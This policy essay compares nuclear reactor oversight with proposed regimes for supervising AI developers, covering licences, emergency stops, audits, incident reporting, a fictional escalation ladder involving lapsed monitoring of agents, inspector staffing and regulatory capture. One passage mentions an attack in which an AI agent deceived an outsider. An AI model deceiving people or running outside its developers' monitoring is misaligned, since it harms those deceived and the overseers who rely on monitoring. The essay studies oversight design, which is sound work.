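The Reactor Oversight Process depends on the licence. Operating a reactor without a licence is illegal, so the NRC can attach conditions to the licence, demand access and order a shutdown. Wills's proposal would similarly ban certain activities, such as training a model above a set size, unless the developer submits to supervision. This would give the regulator power over developers from the start, but officials could also use that power to hold up harmless work.

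Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could order a dangerous activity to stop in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits protect developers from arbitrary orders, but they would make the power hard to use against a slow decline in safety practices, where no single harm is imminent.

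The current federal approach is less orderly. An executive order of June 2026 asks for up to a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, AI developers have the same problem that licensees had with the Watch List, because the government can take severe action but has not told them what would trigger it.

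### The fixed baseline

The AI equivalent of the NRC's baseline inspection could take place on a fixed schedule, like OpenAI's yearly audit, or in response to events such as a new model. Under the EU Code, outside evaluators should have at least 20 business days with a model before release, about the same as the month in the American order.

If a developer releases a model every four months, an annual audit would directly examine only one in three. Inspections tied to releases may come too late, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before customers get it. ARI therefore counts internal use as deployment, and OpenAI would add periodic assessments that cover highly capable internal systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing things such as management, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated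 monitoring of whatever changes daily.

The baseline should also include the developer's working practices. As ARI points out, model tests can reveal that a developer didn't respond when its model reached a dangerous capability, but inspectors have to examine the developer itself to find out that nobody ran the tests.

Inspectors would have to sample, as they do at reactors. They could pick a few recent releases, incidents and internal projects, and check whether the required tests took place, the monitoring worked and staff had fixed earlier faults. Some of the choices should be random so that the developer can't predict them.

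### What developers report

Nuclear licensees report performance indicators every quarter, whereas AI reporting mostly covers incidents. California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment. Because a death has a longer deadline than an infrastructure disruption, the EU deadlines reflect how urgently the authorities need to know and can't be used to rank severity.

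California's categories seem to leave out some near misses. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, July's attack on the software project seems to fall outside all of them, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived an outsider rather than evading its developer's controls. A regulator that wants early warnings would have to ask for reports of failed attacks too.

ARI proposes measures closer to the NRC's indicators, though only for the automation of AI research. Every quarter, developers would report the share of their computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the results that a person examines. They would report major changes within four business days. An auditor can check these figures against records, which makes them harder to adjust than a developer's own estimate of its risk. Nobody yet knows what value should count as White, so the regulator would have to collect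 the figures for a while before setting thresholds.

### Who grades the findings

NRC staff grade inspection findings, and the licensee can argue its case but does not take part in the decision. An AI regulator could do the same, or it could leave grading to private auditors or to the developer.

The accord relies on auditors that the developers hire, but it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might also assess controls that it had helped to design. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does lack these definitions.

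Private auditors can pay more than a government and can probably recruit faster. But a company seldom rehires an auditor who gives it bad grades. ARI would route the fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of its income an auditor can get from one developer and, once the market is mature, have the government assign one of the two auditors for each type of risk. These measures weaken the incentive to please the client. Still, giving a grade that can stop a release is a use of public power, which is a good reason for officials to make the final decision even if private auditors gather the evidence.

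Each report should also state its assurance level. Auditors at Level 1 may find nothing only because they believed what the developer told them, so a clean Level 1 report should not lead to lighter inspection.

### Automatic responses, the way out and publication

Automatic responses like those in the Action Matrix are predictable and hard to bargain away, but they make developers contest each grade harder. Discretion lets officials consider unusual facts, but they may hesitate to act against a powerful company. OpenAI would leave the release decision to the developer, which would have to publish the evaluation's findings and its response. Publication puts some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but much less on one whose customers care mainly about capability.

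A licensee leaves Column 2 or 3 by passing an inspection. An AI regulator could instead let restrictions expire after a set time, or lift them when the developer replaces the faulty model. Expiry protects a developer from a slow regulator, but the restrictions could end before the fault is fixed. Replacing the model may not fix the fault either, because if it was in how the developer tests or monitors its models, the next model may have the same problem. The regulator should therefore record the finding against the practice that failed, and keep it open until inspectors have seen the practice work.

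The NRC publishes its grades and the reasons for them, except on security matters. ARI would publish developers' frameworks and a yearly overview but keep most filings on research automation confidential. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish shortened or redacted audit reports. Secrecy is easier to justify for AI safeguards than for most reactor faults, because a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do it. A regulator could publish the grade and the type of failing immediately, and the technical details once the problem is fixed.

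### An illustrative ladder

The four steps below are an invented example. They use the illustrative severity scale, on which Level 1 means no harm outside the developer and Level 4 means serious harm that happened or that nothing dependable was in place to prevent.

| Step | What puts a developer there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Only Level 1 findings, or Level 2 findings that the developer reported itself | Routine inspection |
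| 2. Targeted inspection | A Level 2 finding that someone else discovered | The developer explains the cause within 30 days, and inspectors check the repair |
| 3. Restricted release | A Level 3 finding, or three open Level 2 findings | Inspectors look for the same weakness elsewhere, and the developer may not release a more capable model until they are satisfied |
| 4. Stop | A Level 4 finding | The regulator orders the affected activity to stop and has 72 hours to ask a court for an extension |

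The regulator issues a provisional grade within ten working days, and the grade takes effect at once. Officials can depart from the table if they publish their reasons. The rule about three Level 2 findings treats repeated failings as a sign that the developer is not fixing their causes. It does not add up the findings' risks.

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, plans to release a new model on 22 June.

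| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Larkfield's staff discover that monitoring of one team's agents was off for 12 days, and report it (Level 2) | 1 |
| 18 May | An inspector finds the same fault in another team's system, where it lasted five weeks (Level 2) | 2 |
| 9 June | While checking the repair, inspectors find that agents with access to customers' software also ran unmonitored (provisional Level 3) | 3 |
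| 21 July | A panel hears Larkfield's objections and confirms Level 3 | 3 |
| 14 August | Inspectors confirm that monitoring works in every team and that an alarm goes off if it stops | 1, with extra checks for six months |

Larkfield argues in July that its customers test all changes to their software, so serious harm was never realistic. The panel answers that some customers don't test, and that Larkfield had no way of knowing which. If an agent had seriously damaged a customer's systems, the finding would have been Level 4.

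The release comes 53 days late. Under OpenAI's proposal, Larkfield could have released the model on 22 June after publishing the criticism and its response, but customers would have used it for more than seven weeks before anyone confirmed that the monitoring worked. If the panel had lowered the grade to Level 2, Larkfield would have lost 29 days because of a provisional grade that turned out to be wrong. Some mistakes of this kind are the tradeoff, under the ladder, for acting before the model is released.

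### Speed

The ladder would hardly work without provisional grades. The NRC aims to issue a final grade within 255 days. If Larkfield's regulator took that long from 9 June, it would issue the grade on 19 February. A developer that releases a new model every four months would have released two by then. Audit conclusions can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

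The proposals differ on whether a developer must wait when a decision is delayed. Under ARI's blueprint, a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate should halt further development or deployment until it is resolved, which gives the regulator little reason to hurry. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline, which gives the developer a reason to delay providing information. A compromise would be to set a deadline, extend it for any time the developer owes the regulator information, and require a court's approval for any hold that lasts past the deadline.

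### Few firms and scarce inspectors

The NRC oversaw 103 reactors when it launched the Reactor Oversight Process, and could try it on thirteen of them. Only six companies signed the White House accord. A trial on two of them would leave four for comparison, and those four would differ from the two in many ways besides how they were overseen.

It would also take years to find out whether the ladder worked. Suppose each of the six developers has a serious finding every two years on average, or three a year in total. Even if nothing improved, about 20 per cent of years would have one serious finding or none. One good year would therefore be weak evidence, and the regulator would need other measures, such as how quickly developers detect and repair faults.

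Close oversight is practical because there are so few developers. At the NRC's pre-2026 baseline of 2,018 hours per site, six developers would need about 12,100 hours of inspection a year. If each inspector spends 1,000 hours a year on direct inspection, about twelve could do it. Staffing at the level of bank supervision would take many more people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest banking groups, and at that rate six developers would need 90 to 120.

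Either number is small for a government, but the skills are rare. An experienced NRC inspector needs another 18 to 24 months to become a senior risk analyst, and AI models would change several times during training that long. OpenAI suggests special hiring rules, competitive pay and temporary tours of duty for industry experts. AI could do part of the inspection work, such as searching logs for gaps in monitoring. But inspectors should be careful about using a developer's model to inspect that developer, because the model might share the weakness they are looking for.

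### Capture and political pressure

Wills regards capture as a particular danger where companies can pay much more than the government. The NRC limits how long a resident may stay at one site. ARI would also rotate examiners and restrict their moves to and from the companies they examine. But with six developers, examiners would have few places to rotate to. A long ban on joining a developer after leaving the regulator would make recruitment harder, because it would shut inspectors out of most jobs that use their skills. The regulator could reduce the risk of capture without deterring applicants by pairing each long-serving inspector with a newcomer and having people from outside the team grade the findings.

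Experts who take leave from industry to serve temporarily as inspectors bring current knowledge, but they may soon be working for a company they inspected or for its competitor.

An administration that wants faster development might press the regulator to lower a grade, and one in dispute with a company might press for a higher one. A hold on one developer also helps its five competitors, so each has a reason to lobby. A published ladder makes interference easier to see, because officials who depart from it must explain why. It offers less protection against changes to the ladder itself, such as the NRC's rewriting of its own process in 2026. ARI tries to prevent this by forbidding the regulator to reduce the level of safety that its standards require. That would stop a gradual weakening, but it could also preserve a requirement that proved expensive and useless. The scheme would expire after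 nine years unless Congress renewed it, which gives opponents a second chance to end it.

### Discouraged self-reporting

A developer that expects a report to delay its next release may choose not to report a problem. Suppose a hold on the release costs $50 million (an invented figure), and concealment brings the same hold plus a $1 million fine (California's maximum for one violation) if the regulator finds out. On average, concealment is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds 98 per cent. If that chance is 25 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to make reporting cheaper.

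Credit for reporting can work better than a fine. If a developer that reports its own Level 2 failing stays at Step 1 and spends only $2 million on extra checks, reporting costs less than staying silent once the chance of discovery passes about 4 per cent. The NRC now gives licensees similar credit for White findings. ARI would protect developers that correct errors in their own filings in good faith, and would never penalise a developer solely for a truthful disclosure.

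The ladder gives no such credit at Levels 3 and 4, where the regulator most needs to hear about problems. The regulator can't ignore a serious danger just because the developer was honest about it, but it could shorten the hold for honest developers by inspecting them first, and move any developer that concealed a failing up a step. Whistleblower protections, which SB 53 and the EU Code both include, also help, because a company is less likely to hide a problem that any of its engineers can safely report.
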